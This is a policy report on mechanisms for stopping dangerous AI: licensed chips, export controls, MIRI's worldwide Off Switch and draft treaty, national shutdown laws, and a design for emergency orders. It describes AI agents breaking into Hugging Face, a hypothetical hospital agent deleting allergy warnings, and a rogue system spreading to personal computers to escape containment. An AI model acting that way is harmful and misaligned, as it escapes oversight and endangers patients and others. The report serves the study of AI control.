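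Even a perfect location check would not reveal whether a chip was training a frontier model or answering customers' questions, or which company was renting it.

### Chips that need a licence to run

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed licensed chips that would each contain a small security processor. The processor would check for a valid licence, a short digital file naming the chip and setting an expiry date. Only the licensing body could sign a licence, and the owner would have to obtain a new one before the old one expired. Without a valid licence, the chip would not run, or would run very slowly. Phones and games consoles already use similar checks to block unapproved software.

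Licences could stop a system in a country whose government refused to help, which no location check can do. But with 30-day licences, a dangerous system could keep running for up to 30 days after the regulator decides to stop it. One-day licences would let the regulator act much faster, but a failure at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and banks around the world within a day. Licences would also apply to chips rather than to a particular model, so the regulator would need to know which chips the model was using, and its operator could move it to chips with time left on their licences.

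An attacker who stole the regulator's signing key could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, and one who broke into the licensing system could block renewals for everyone else. The chips would also have to resist tampering by owners who can open them in a laboratory, which is much harder than resisting an attack over the internet.

No major chipmaker appears to sell data-centre AI chips that work this way. Nvidia's new software reports where chips are but does not make them depend on a government licence, and none of the three bills would require one. Licensed chips are still a research project, so an official could not rely on them in an emergency. If manufacturers began fitting the mechanism, it would not affect chips already sold unless those chips could accept it as a software update and their owners agreed to install it.

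### Who has the chips

Public estimates of AI computing power by country are rough and somewhat dated. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance of the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and Chinese companies disclose little. Epoch AI also counted chips by location, so chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share.

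If those proportions are roughly right, American officials could reach most of the world's AI computing power directly through domestic law. Chip controls matter for the rest, but some of it is already outside those controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

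Official policy may matter more than smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than six times that median estimate. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 sales to China. If the chips had shipped, Chinese buyers would have legally received far more computing power than smugglers probably supplied in a year.

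### Smuggling and substitutes

Chip smuggling is still a large business. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rounds's bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. That may be a cheap way to find diverted chips, because smuggling on this scale takes many people and any of them could report it.

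Even when chips leak, the controls hinder developers, because one who has to buy through front companies pays more, waits longer and cannot easily get faulty chips repaired. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had used restricted Nvidia chips for its AI model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If so, enforcement failed in that case, but DeepSeek still wanted American chips badly enough to get around the rules.

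In the longer term, Chinese substitutes are the more serious problem. Huawei already designs AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them with older equipment. Each American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy these chips, and the extra revenue funds better ones. The MATCH Act would partly address this by limiting the equipment available to Huawei and SMIC, but it would also give Chinese equipment makers a captive market. The controls could gain several years or only a few, and nobody can show in advance which.

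Tracking could also cost American companies sales in friendly countries. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. Even governments that doubt the allegation may worry about buying hardware that another country can track or switch off. The June amendment addresses this worry by rejecting kill switches and telling Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when it considers stronger mechanisms. It would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and untracked foreign chips had become plentiful. These protections are reasonable for exporters, but they remove most of the mechanism's value for a shutdown.

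### Future supply and running systems

Suppose a foreign developer has 100,000 chips and plans to double that number every year. If the United States and its allies cut off all sales today, the developer would have 100,000 chips in two years instead of 400,000. This would greatly limit the models it could train, although better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips. But the cut-off wouldn't immediately stop the developer from running any of its existing models, because it would still have its current chips.

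Chip controls can therefore slow a class of AI development, which makes them more like a partial halt than a shutdown order. They also work best when nobody expects them, because warning gives companies time to stockpile. The MATCH Act would give China's chipmakers five to ten months' warning, depending on the version and on extensions. Both versions require officials to explain how they would prevent stockpiling during an extension.

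A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November comes closer to controlling chips already in use. Kasanmascheff explains that a data-centre operator abroad may need a licence if it starts using covered chips already on its site to supply significant computing power to a company with headquarters in China. Commerce can refuse the licence even if the chips left the United States long ago. An operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply, but one that already has enough chips, or can buy them from Huawei, has much less to lose by ignoring the rule.

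## A proposed worldwide off switch: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design

Chip controls can slow foreign developers, but they don't stop the chips those developers already own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a far more ambitious system that would let governments find the world's large groups of AI chips, inspect what they are doing and halt dangerous development everywhere. Its researchers published the idea in May 2025, a list of technical requirements in July and a draft international agreement in November. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

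### Building the switch before deciding to use it

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch before they need it. In a crisis, officials could not quickly train inspectors or register chips whose sale nobody had recorded.

The May agenda leaves open who would control the switch. Its examples of a "legitimate authority" are the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of countries. An American order would bind foreign developers only as far as the United States could coerce them, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto a UN order.

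The switch could have several settings, such as a short or a long halt, or a halt on development that leaves existing products running. If governments used it in an emergency, they would first contain the dangerous system, then pause frontier work for months or years while they prepared a moratorium that might last decades. The United States might start the pause alone and negotiate while its lead lasted, but Barnett and Scher doubt that a purely domestic halt would be stable for long.

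Much of the agenda is a list of about 400 research questions, some of them very basic. For example, would an Off Switch that worked only inside the United States be a useful minimum version? How many false alarms should a government accept to avoid missing a real danger? Could the president halt AI development tomorrow? The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the government could get models taken offline quickly, but it did not require anyone to stop training.

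### What a halt would require

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sorts 35 measures into six groups and adds a separate list for emergencies.

| Group | What it limits | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Secret clusters of chips | Sales records and inspections |
| Limiting manufacture | Growth in the world's computing power | Control over a few factories and their suppliers |
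| Monitoring compute | Large training runs and, if necessary, inference | Knowing where the chips are |
| Monitoring developers | Hidden projects and undisclosed abilities | Access to companies, and staff willing to talk |
| Preventing spread | Copies of weights and of secret training methods | Acting before a release or a theft |
| Limiting research | Methods that need fewer chips | Agreement on which research is dangerous |
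| Emergency shutdown | A system already doing harm | Knowing where it is running |

A weakness in one group causes problems for the others. A government that does not know where the chips are can enforce a training limit only against companies that volunteer the information. If a dangerous model has already spread, a limit on training comes too late, and officials also have to monitor inference, which involves far more machines because running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Better algorithms also make monitoring harder by letting a developer do more with a small, undetected cluster.

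The paper grades each measure by how ready the technology is. Fifteen get the top grade, meaning no technical obstacle remains. They include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and checking that a chip factory has shut down. Another 12 need significant work. The remaining eight lack working prototypes or a full definition. These include chips that enforce limits on their own use, monitoring of consumer computers, and models that nobody can retrain for a dangerous purpose. A halt that began soon would therefore rely mainly on on-site inspections.

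The grades cover only engineering. Closing a factory in Taiwan scores well because satellites could confirm the closure, even though persuading Taiwan to close it would be extremely difficult.

The emergency measures depend on how far a system has spread. If it is running in a few data centres, officials could trace it by its internet address and switch off the machines. Identity checks by cloud companies could make it harder for the system to rent more. If copies have reached large numbers of personal computers, the paper suggests desperate measures, including cutting power to parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area, and releasing aggressive cyberweapons. Barnett and colleagues do not know whether any of these would work. They would also do enormous damage, which is a good reason to keep a dangerous system inside known data centres.

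### The draft agreement

The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles. They describe its numbers as best guesses.

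The United States and China would govern the agreement together as its first Executive Council. A technical body under the council would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join once the two leading AI powers have agreed, partly because only members could keep large numbers of AI chips.

The agreement divides training runs into three bands by total computing work:

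- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one in the Sanders and Casar bill and a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but further training of any model that predates the agreement could not exceed 10²³ operations.

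To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then visit the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse approval. A Brazilian company training a mid-sized model, for example, would need written permission from two foreign governments.

#### Finding and watching the chips

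Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000, so few individuals would own a cluster that large. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Clusters small enough to go unmonitored would therefore be too slow for most prohibited runs, at least with the algorithms of 2025.

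Inspectors could use cameras, power readings and limits on the cables between chips. Chips have to exchange far more data during training than during inference, when they answer users' questions, so slow connections allow inference but make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

The largest data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. Each H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much as a small city. A government could hide the building inside a mountain and generate power there, but the generators would still need fuel. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that 10,000 advanced chips running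 on diesel would need about one tanker truck a day.

Smaller clusters are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily governments could find 1,000 chips, yet a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. They also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The agreement gives members 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility, but Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years to find and register the smallest ones. Even members doing their best to comply would be in breach for most of that time.

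If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so as the text stands, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The same rule appears to apply to a finding that a member has broken the agreement. The two governments would therefore have to monitor each other through their own intelligence services, which the agreement encourages, and rely on the fear of how the other might respond to deter cheating.

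#### Limits on research

The agreement would restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for training across many scattered sites, which inspectors might miss. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. This distinction would be hard to maintain, since a faster training method for a medical model might work just as well on a general one.

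Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and think a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. A government might be able to keep track of that many people. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

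#### Countries outside the agreement

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-member countries. People in those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, unless the members banned that too.

If there is credible evidence that any country, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try, the agreement would let a member sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Sanctions and diplomacy would have to come first, except in an emergency. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that had never joined would have made no such promise, and it could treat a strike as an act of war. If it had nuclear weapons, the strike might lead to nuclear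 war, one of the disasters the treaty is supposed to prevent.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but only by giving up its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment or making them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Enforcing the withdrawal condition against the United States or China would be even harder. Scher and colleagues suggest a stronger option, in which each of the two countries installs a kill switch in the other's data centres, but leave it out of the draft.

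### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Like the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, the agreement's limits would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing work needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing. It would take about two years for a run at the limit to match what a run at the Sanders and Casar threshold can achieve today, and a little over four years to match one at the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

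Progress could be faster than the average. The same researchers credit the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, with a 7.2-fold saving in computation. Another advance of that size, on top of three ordinary years, would raise the total saving from 27-fold to about 194-fold. The table compares the threefold trend with two faster, illustrative rates. The last column shows how long 16 unmonitored H100s would need, after three years of progress at each rate, to match a run that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

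| Yearly gain in efficiency | A fixed limit after three years permits what once took | After five years | Time needed by 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 243 times as much | 27 days |
| 5 times | 125 times as much | 3,125 times as much | 6 days |
| 10 times | 1,000 times as much | 100,000 times as much | 18 hours |

The last column is the most worrying for the agreement. The 16-chip rule works because a cluster that small would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Three years of progress at the historical rate would cut that to less than a month. To keep the original protection, the technical body would have to reduce the limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6, so even a single chip would require an inspector. Officials would then have to consider gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and think it would be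 wrong anyway.

The draft addresses this in two ways. The head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately if delay threatened security, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The restrictions on research are meant to slow the erosion. These restrictions are probably the most objectionable part of the agreement, but without them or repeated cuts to the limits, the rest would stop working within a few years.

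This also casts doubt on Barnett and colleagues' suggestion in the July paper that halting AI chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. If efficiency kept tripling every year, existing chips could do 27 times as much after three years. The suggestion holds only if a shortage of chips also slows the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett and Scher list that as an open question, because researchers need chips to run experiments but might also work harder on efficiency when they have fewer.

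The draft is also becoming outdated. The institute based its training limits on the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate, a training run at the legal maximum would now match one of more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations then. That is about the size of the run behind DeepSeek-V3, which the institute gave as an example of a model near the frontier. The institute also proposed only light controls on inference, because the models of August 2025 did not seem dangerous enough to need more. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone training a new model, and a limit on training would not have stopped them. An agreement written today would need stronger rules for running existing models, which the institute warns would be more invasive.

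### What one country could do alone

Many of the measures begin with domestic law. A country could register its own AI chips, send inspectors to its data centres, require companies to protect their weights and restrict the release of powerful open models. It could also cap training runs or stop funding certain research. Scher and colleagues suggest preparations that would need no treaty, including confidential reports from AI companies to officials, a government team to assess models, emergency plans, and research into chips whose activity can be verified.

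Some of these steps are still useful if no other country follows. A chip register, for example, would help officials carry out a shutdown order against a single dangerous system. But a domestic cap on training or research loses much of its value if rivals carry on.

Barnett and colleagues say that, as a last resort, a single country could halt chip production worldwide, but they do not explain how. The United States could try to cut off Taiwan's factories from American equipment and software, which would also threaten the supply of chips for phones and cars. Otherwise it would have to use force. Barnett and colleagues hope that the mere possibility of a halt would persuade rivals to cooperate, but it could just as easily persuade them to build factories out of reach.

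No country acting alone can be sure that the others have stopped. It can collect intelligence, but it cannot put inspectors in foreign data centres, interview foreign researchers or shut down copies of a model abroad without consent or force.

### Would it concentrate power?

Barnett and Scher say that building an Off Switch and preparing to halt AI "runs relatively little risk of authoritarian control". They mainly compare this with a world in which the United States races to superintelligence and then imposes its will on everyone else. A treaty with equal obligations for all its members looks safer than that.

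But the same paper calls central control of computing power a "major risk" during a long moratorium. It rates the Off Switch as middling on lock-in, no better than a world "similar to that of today", in which companies develop AI with little government involvement. By November, however, Scher and colleagues were saying that the present course carries "far greater" authoritarian risk than their agreement. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. The two views are compatible if today's arrangement is about to give way to something worse, which the institute believes. But someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or impossible has little reason to accept the comparison, because to them the agreement would create a new surveillance system to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

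The institute replies that governments already do similar things. American nuclear power plants have resident federal inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without an inspector on site. Those are fair precedents for inspecting data centres, but not for restricting which ideas scientists may publish. The closest American precedent for the research limits is the rule that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

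The draft contains some real protections. The United States and China would each have a veto, so neither could use the technical body against other countries without the other's consent. Whistleblowers could report violations anonymously, and members would have to offer them asylum. Any member could complain that another had misused its right to attack.

The veto protects the US and Chinese governments much better than it protects anyone else. A member could launch a cyberattack or an airstrike without a vote, and the Executive Council would review it only afterwards. If the attacker sat on the council, it could apparently block a finding against itself. Other countries could propose amendments but not vote on them, and would have to follow whatever the two governments agreed. The technical body would have to pass all its information to those governments, including what it learned from other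 countries' companies. Military data centres might get lighter inspections than commercial ones, so the rules could weigh more heavily on companies and universities than on the governments most able to abuse AI.

The agreement also gives individuals and companies no appeal, because only governments can raise a dispute. A researcher whose work became illegal overnight would depend on their own country's courts, which would be little help where judges do not rule against the government. Anthropic had no hearing when the United States restricted its models in June 2026, but foreign companies could keep developing their own, which they could not do under a worldwide system.

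Adding more countries to the council and creating an independent appeals body would help with some of this. The hardest choice is how the halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting it, including a research field with years of success at making AI safe, but these are not in the treaty text. The agreement has no end date, and permanently relaxing its restrictions requires consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely. If the halt expired unless both countries renewed it, either could end it by not renewing. The institute chose the version that is harder to end because it considers superintelligence a greater danger than the two governments in charge.

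## The parts of the smallest workable national design

One country can write its own law for stopping a dangerous AI system, whereas a worldwide halt would need the consent of rival governments. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that lawmakers' proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a shutdown, what it turns off and when it is justified. The table applies the six questions to two older precedents, one improvised AI order, one law in force and five proposals.

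| Case | Who orders? | What must stop? | On what trigger? | By what means? | With what review? | On what restart conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX grounding (2019) | FAA Administrator | Two named variants | Evidence linking two crashes | Airlines obey or risk their certificates | Federal appeals court | An approved repair, then work on each aircraft |
| Gulf moratorium (2010) | Interior Secretary | Deepwater drilling | One blowout and a safety report | Rig operators stop work | A court blocked it within four weeks | A date, six months away |
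| Order against Anthropic (2026) | Commerce Secretary | Foreign access to two models | A reported jailbreak; no published finding | Anthropic's own controls | None before it ended | Private negotiation |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | Systems that large companies offer to others | A listed incident | Controls the law requires | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | None |
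| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | A frontier model, including its training | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, under threat of fines and prison | A hearing; courts mostly after a final order | Criteria in the order, which also expires |
| Sobel's amendment (proposal) | A Secretary of State | A data centre or the AI systems in it | A compromised network and a catastrophic risk | Required equipment and drills | Judicial review; a High Court route after enforcement | A post-mortem that nobody has to approve |
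| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A model's supply in Europe | A "necessary and appropriate" measure | The provider's own controls | EU courts | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | A department that does not exist yet | All large training runs | None; the pause starts at once | Fear of prosecution | Unclear | A staffed department with rules |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement (draft) | The US and China together | Training above 10²⁴ operations | None; a standing ban | Registered chips and inspectors | Governments only | Consent of both countries |

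The 737 MAX grounding is the most complete example, but it relied on a certification system that doesn't exist for AI models. Among the AI proposals, the FRONTIER Act has the best rules for ending an order, while the Kill Switch Act and Sobel's amendment do more to ensure that someone can carry one out. A minimum design needs both kinds of provision. The superintelligence ban and the worldwide agreement don't require a finding about any particular system, so they contribute little to the design of a power to stop one.

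### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has tried to measure how often harmful AI is stopped in practice. He used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved differences between their answers using rules he had registered in advance, and judged many of the hardest cases himself.

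He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies or other private bodies, 58 were government orders and 41 were court orders. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. A technical control inside the system stopped the remaining 32.

No incident was impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, either legal authority was missing (506 cases) or technical means were (126 cases). Among these 632, authority was missing in 92% of the cases involving economic harm, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. For autonomous systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, technical means were missing in 30 cases out of 35. A law that gave an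 official the power to issue orders but required nobody to build controls would therefore be weakest against autonomous systems.

The 80% figure overstates how much of the problem a shutdown authority could solve. Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete, so a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot counts as unstopped, although no official could have intervened in the seconds before it. The database also misses dangers that someone stopped quietly. In 80% of incidents, Claude and Codex agreed on what stopped the system, but they agreed on what could have stopped it in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen mostly for their difficulty, and changed five.

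The finding that law was usually the missing element is also fragile. Under the study's rules, harm from AI-generated material that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, counts as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. The result for autonomous systems hardly depends on this rule, but it comes from an exploratory breakdown. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The study supports requiring working controls, but it is weak evidence about frontier models in data centres.

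### Forty instruments and two layers of reform

Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop provisions: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. If those counted as one entry, the proportion would be seven out of 28. Perez leaves out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, and does not claim to have covered every country.

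The content of the provisions matters more than the ratio. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to carry it out. The EU's rules for high-risk systems have the opposite gap, since they call for a stop button but give no public authority the power to use it. None of the forty instruments covers the servers, processors or power supply that an AI deployment runs on.

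Perez proposes two layers of reform, which he compares to climate policy's division between reducing a risk and adapting to the harm that still occurs. The first layer would ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system. Companies that control part of a deployment would have to maintain a way to stop it and agree on a joint plan before the system goes into use. An agency could give emergency orders to infrastructure companies. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence.

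The second layer is for stops that fail or come too late. Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would need a manual switch that anyone could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide a minimum service without AI. Some actions, such as payments, would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could cancel them. Institutions would keep copies of essential records where agents could not reach them.

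These proposals are sensible, but together they go beyond a minimum. An official can give a usable shutdown order even if the country's ovens have no manual switches. But the minimum does include fallback service in hospitals, because an official who expects patients to die when a model goes offline may never dare to give the order.

### Eight parts

The design below combines ideas from the cases and Perez's proposals. No bill contains all eight parts, and nobody has tried them together. The time limits are judgements that a legislature could reasonably change.

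| Part | Smallest workable version |
|---|---|
| An official and a deputy | One office-holder named in the law, with a deputy who can sign at any hour |
| Covered companies | A short published list of frontier developers and the largest hosts, updated every six months |
| Tested shutdown capability | Controls for an account, a group of customers, a feature and a whole model, with a supervised drill twice a year |
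| Access to evidence | A first notice within hours, logs on demand, and direct reports from customers and outside testers |
| Graded orders | The narrowest measure likely to work, with a duty to preserve records |
| Prompt review | Written reasons within 48 hours and a court hearing within a week |
| Automatic expiry | Thirty days, renewable only on current evidence |
| Restart conditions | Tests named in the order, and a certifier independent of the developer and the official |

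If the law does not name an official, agencies may spend the first hours working out who can act. The EU's Act gives its power to the Commission without naming a signatory. Perez notes that the American executive order on advanced AI divides security tasks among five officials and puts none of them in charge. Giving the power to one person makes it easier to abuse, so naming an official is safe only if the law also requires written reasons and review.

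If the law lists the companies it covers by name, each company knows before an emergency whether it is covered. Under the Kill Switch Act's revenue test, a company near the threshold could dispute its status while the model kept running. The list also has to include whoever can operate the controls, which may not be the company with the legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model.

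Officials did not know what controls Anthropic had when they issued the June order against it, so an order restricting foreigners cut off everyone. Drills would reveal the limits of a company's controls, and should also check that attackers cannot tamper with the shutdown control itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware called Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

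Access to evidence would have mattered most in the Hugging Face attack, when the victim could see the harm, OpenAI controlled the agents, and no official had a right to information from either. A duty to report is not enough by itself. California's law, and New York's from January 2027, require developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither lets the recipient of the report stop the model. The Kill Switch Act before the US House of Representatives would let the secretary subpoena documents and testimony, which would help more with an investigation than with an urgent decision.

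The official also needs evidence that does not come from the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital or bank that identifies a serious incident with an AI system must inform the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez would require the hospital or bank to inform both at once. He would also require the regulator to evaluate the system after a credible report and to give a decision, with reasons, by a deadline.

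Without graded orders, an official has to choose between doing too much and doing nothing. The Gulf drilling moratorium failed in court partly because Interior Secretary Salazar had not shown that he considered suspending individual rigs. But when milder orders are available, a developer may argue for one while the harm continues, so it should have to obey an order before contesting it.

No court ruled on the June order before it ended, and the FRONTIER Act would usually allow a provisional order to end before a court ruled on it, too. A hearing within a week would give a judge little time to learn the technical facts, so the first hearing could be limited to whether the official had real evidence and whether a narrower order would have worked, with a full review later.

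Without an expiry date, an official can keep a model offline by doing nothing, as the Kill Switch Act would allow. The US Clean Air Act sets a precedent for a time limit by letting the environmental regulator issue its own emergency order for up to 60 days when going to court first is impracticable. Thirty days should often be enough for a repair, since Anthropic trained a new classifier and had its models back within 18 days. An expiry date could let a faulty model return because an official missed it, so renewal should be simple when current evidence supports it. The Gulf case is a reason to forbid a replacement order based on the same evidence.

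If an order lacks restart conditions, the company has to bargain for its model's return, as Anthropic did, and the official can ask for concessions unrelated to the fault. The FAA took a better approach when it approved the repair separately from the return of each aircraft. Finding a certifier will be the hard part, because few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them depend on developers for money or access.

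The list leaves out a licensing system, a new department and a power to order a general halt, because all six questions have usable answers without them.

### A stop at forty hospitals

Suppose a developer runs a closed model on rented servers. A software firm has used the model to build an agent that updates medication records for 40 hospitals, and one night the agent goes wrong.

- **2:10 am.** A pharmacist notices that the agent has deleted allergy warnings from patients' records. She has the hospital revoke its password and reports the fault to the software firm, the developer and the official's duty desk.
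- **2:40 am.** A second hospital reports the same fault. The duty officer wakes the deputy and demands the agent's logs from the developer.
- **3:15 am.** The deputy signs an order covering only the software firm's accounts. The developer verifies the signature with a key it already holds. The hospitals have 15 minutes to switch to their fallback.
- **3:30 am.** The developer blocks the accounts, cancels instructions that have not yet run, and saves the model's weights and the logs. Hospital staff work from medication lists they printed at midnight, and pharmacists check new prescriptions by hand.
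- **5:00 am.** The logs show the same fault in another firm's agent at a chain of clinics, so the problem probably lies in the model. The deputy orders the developer to stop that version for every customer by 5:30, after giving the clinics the same short warning, and tells the data centres to prepare to isolate the machines.
- **5:30 am.** The developer confirms that it has complied. Officials check this against traffic records from the data centres, which do not need to act.
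- **9:00 am.** The official announces what has stopped and why. The hospitals start comparing their live records with the midnight copies.

The written reasons follow within two days and the hearing within a week. The developer finds the fault, and an outside tester checks the repair and the model's wider behaviour. Customers whose work does not affect patients return first. The hospitals reconnect only after correcting their records.

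The 15-minute warning gives the agent time to delete more allergy warnings, but cutting it off at once could leave a nurse without a medication list. A stop that looks safe can also remove something that was preventing a worse accident. In an example from Perez, an engineer parked a freight train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut off the engine, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, so the brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

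Stopping the agent does not restore the deleted warnings either. The midnight copies help, but they lack the changes doctors made afterwards, so staff also need the logs to tell the agent's changes from the doctors'. An order should therefore protect both the copies and the logs. Among the laws in force that Perez surveyed, only China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services require a provider that stops a service over a security threat to keep the relevant records.

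TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns that businesses relying on a model could be disrupted if the government stopped it. Perez finds that neither existing continuity rules nor AI laws oblige a hospital to keep serving patients without AI. He would require each sector to maintain a defined minimum level of service without AI, which for a hospital means at least enough to triage patients. This could be expensive, because a hospital that uses AI to cut its pharmacy staff might still have to keep enough people to check prescriptions by hand. The official's own office also needs a fallback, because it cannot safely use a model to interpret the logs while deciding whether to shut that model down.

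### Internal models and training

A legislature would have to decide whether the power covers only models with customers, or also models that a developer uses internally or is still training. The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for covering internal models, because one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders whether or not anyone is paying to use it. Developers' voluntary promises do not replace such a power. Perez finds that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to delay or withhold development or deployment in some circumstances, but none provides for halting a model that is already running.

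The arguments against also deserve weight. Researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, so a law that treated each result as an incident would give officials more reports than they could handle and discourage testing. Officials would also learn valuable secrets about unreleased models. An official could damage one company by delaying its training run, because a few weeks can decide who releases first.

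A training run is in some ways easier to stop than a product, because the developer can usually save its progress and resume later, and no users, such as hospitals, lose a service. But stopping one rarely prevents immediate harm. The smallest sensible rule would cover an internal model once it can act outside a sealed test environment. It would allow an order against a training run only on evidence about that particular model. Halting every run above a certain size would need separate legislation.

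### Developers, data centres or both

An order to the developer is usually more precise. The developer can block one group of customers, stop a model at every site at once and repair the fault. But DW points out that the Kill Switch Act, if passed, would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. A developer may also be unaware that its system is responsible, as OpenAI was for several days in July.

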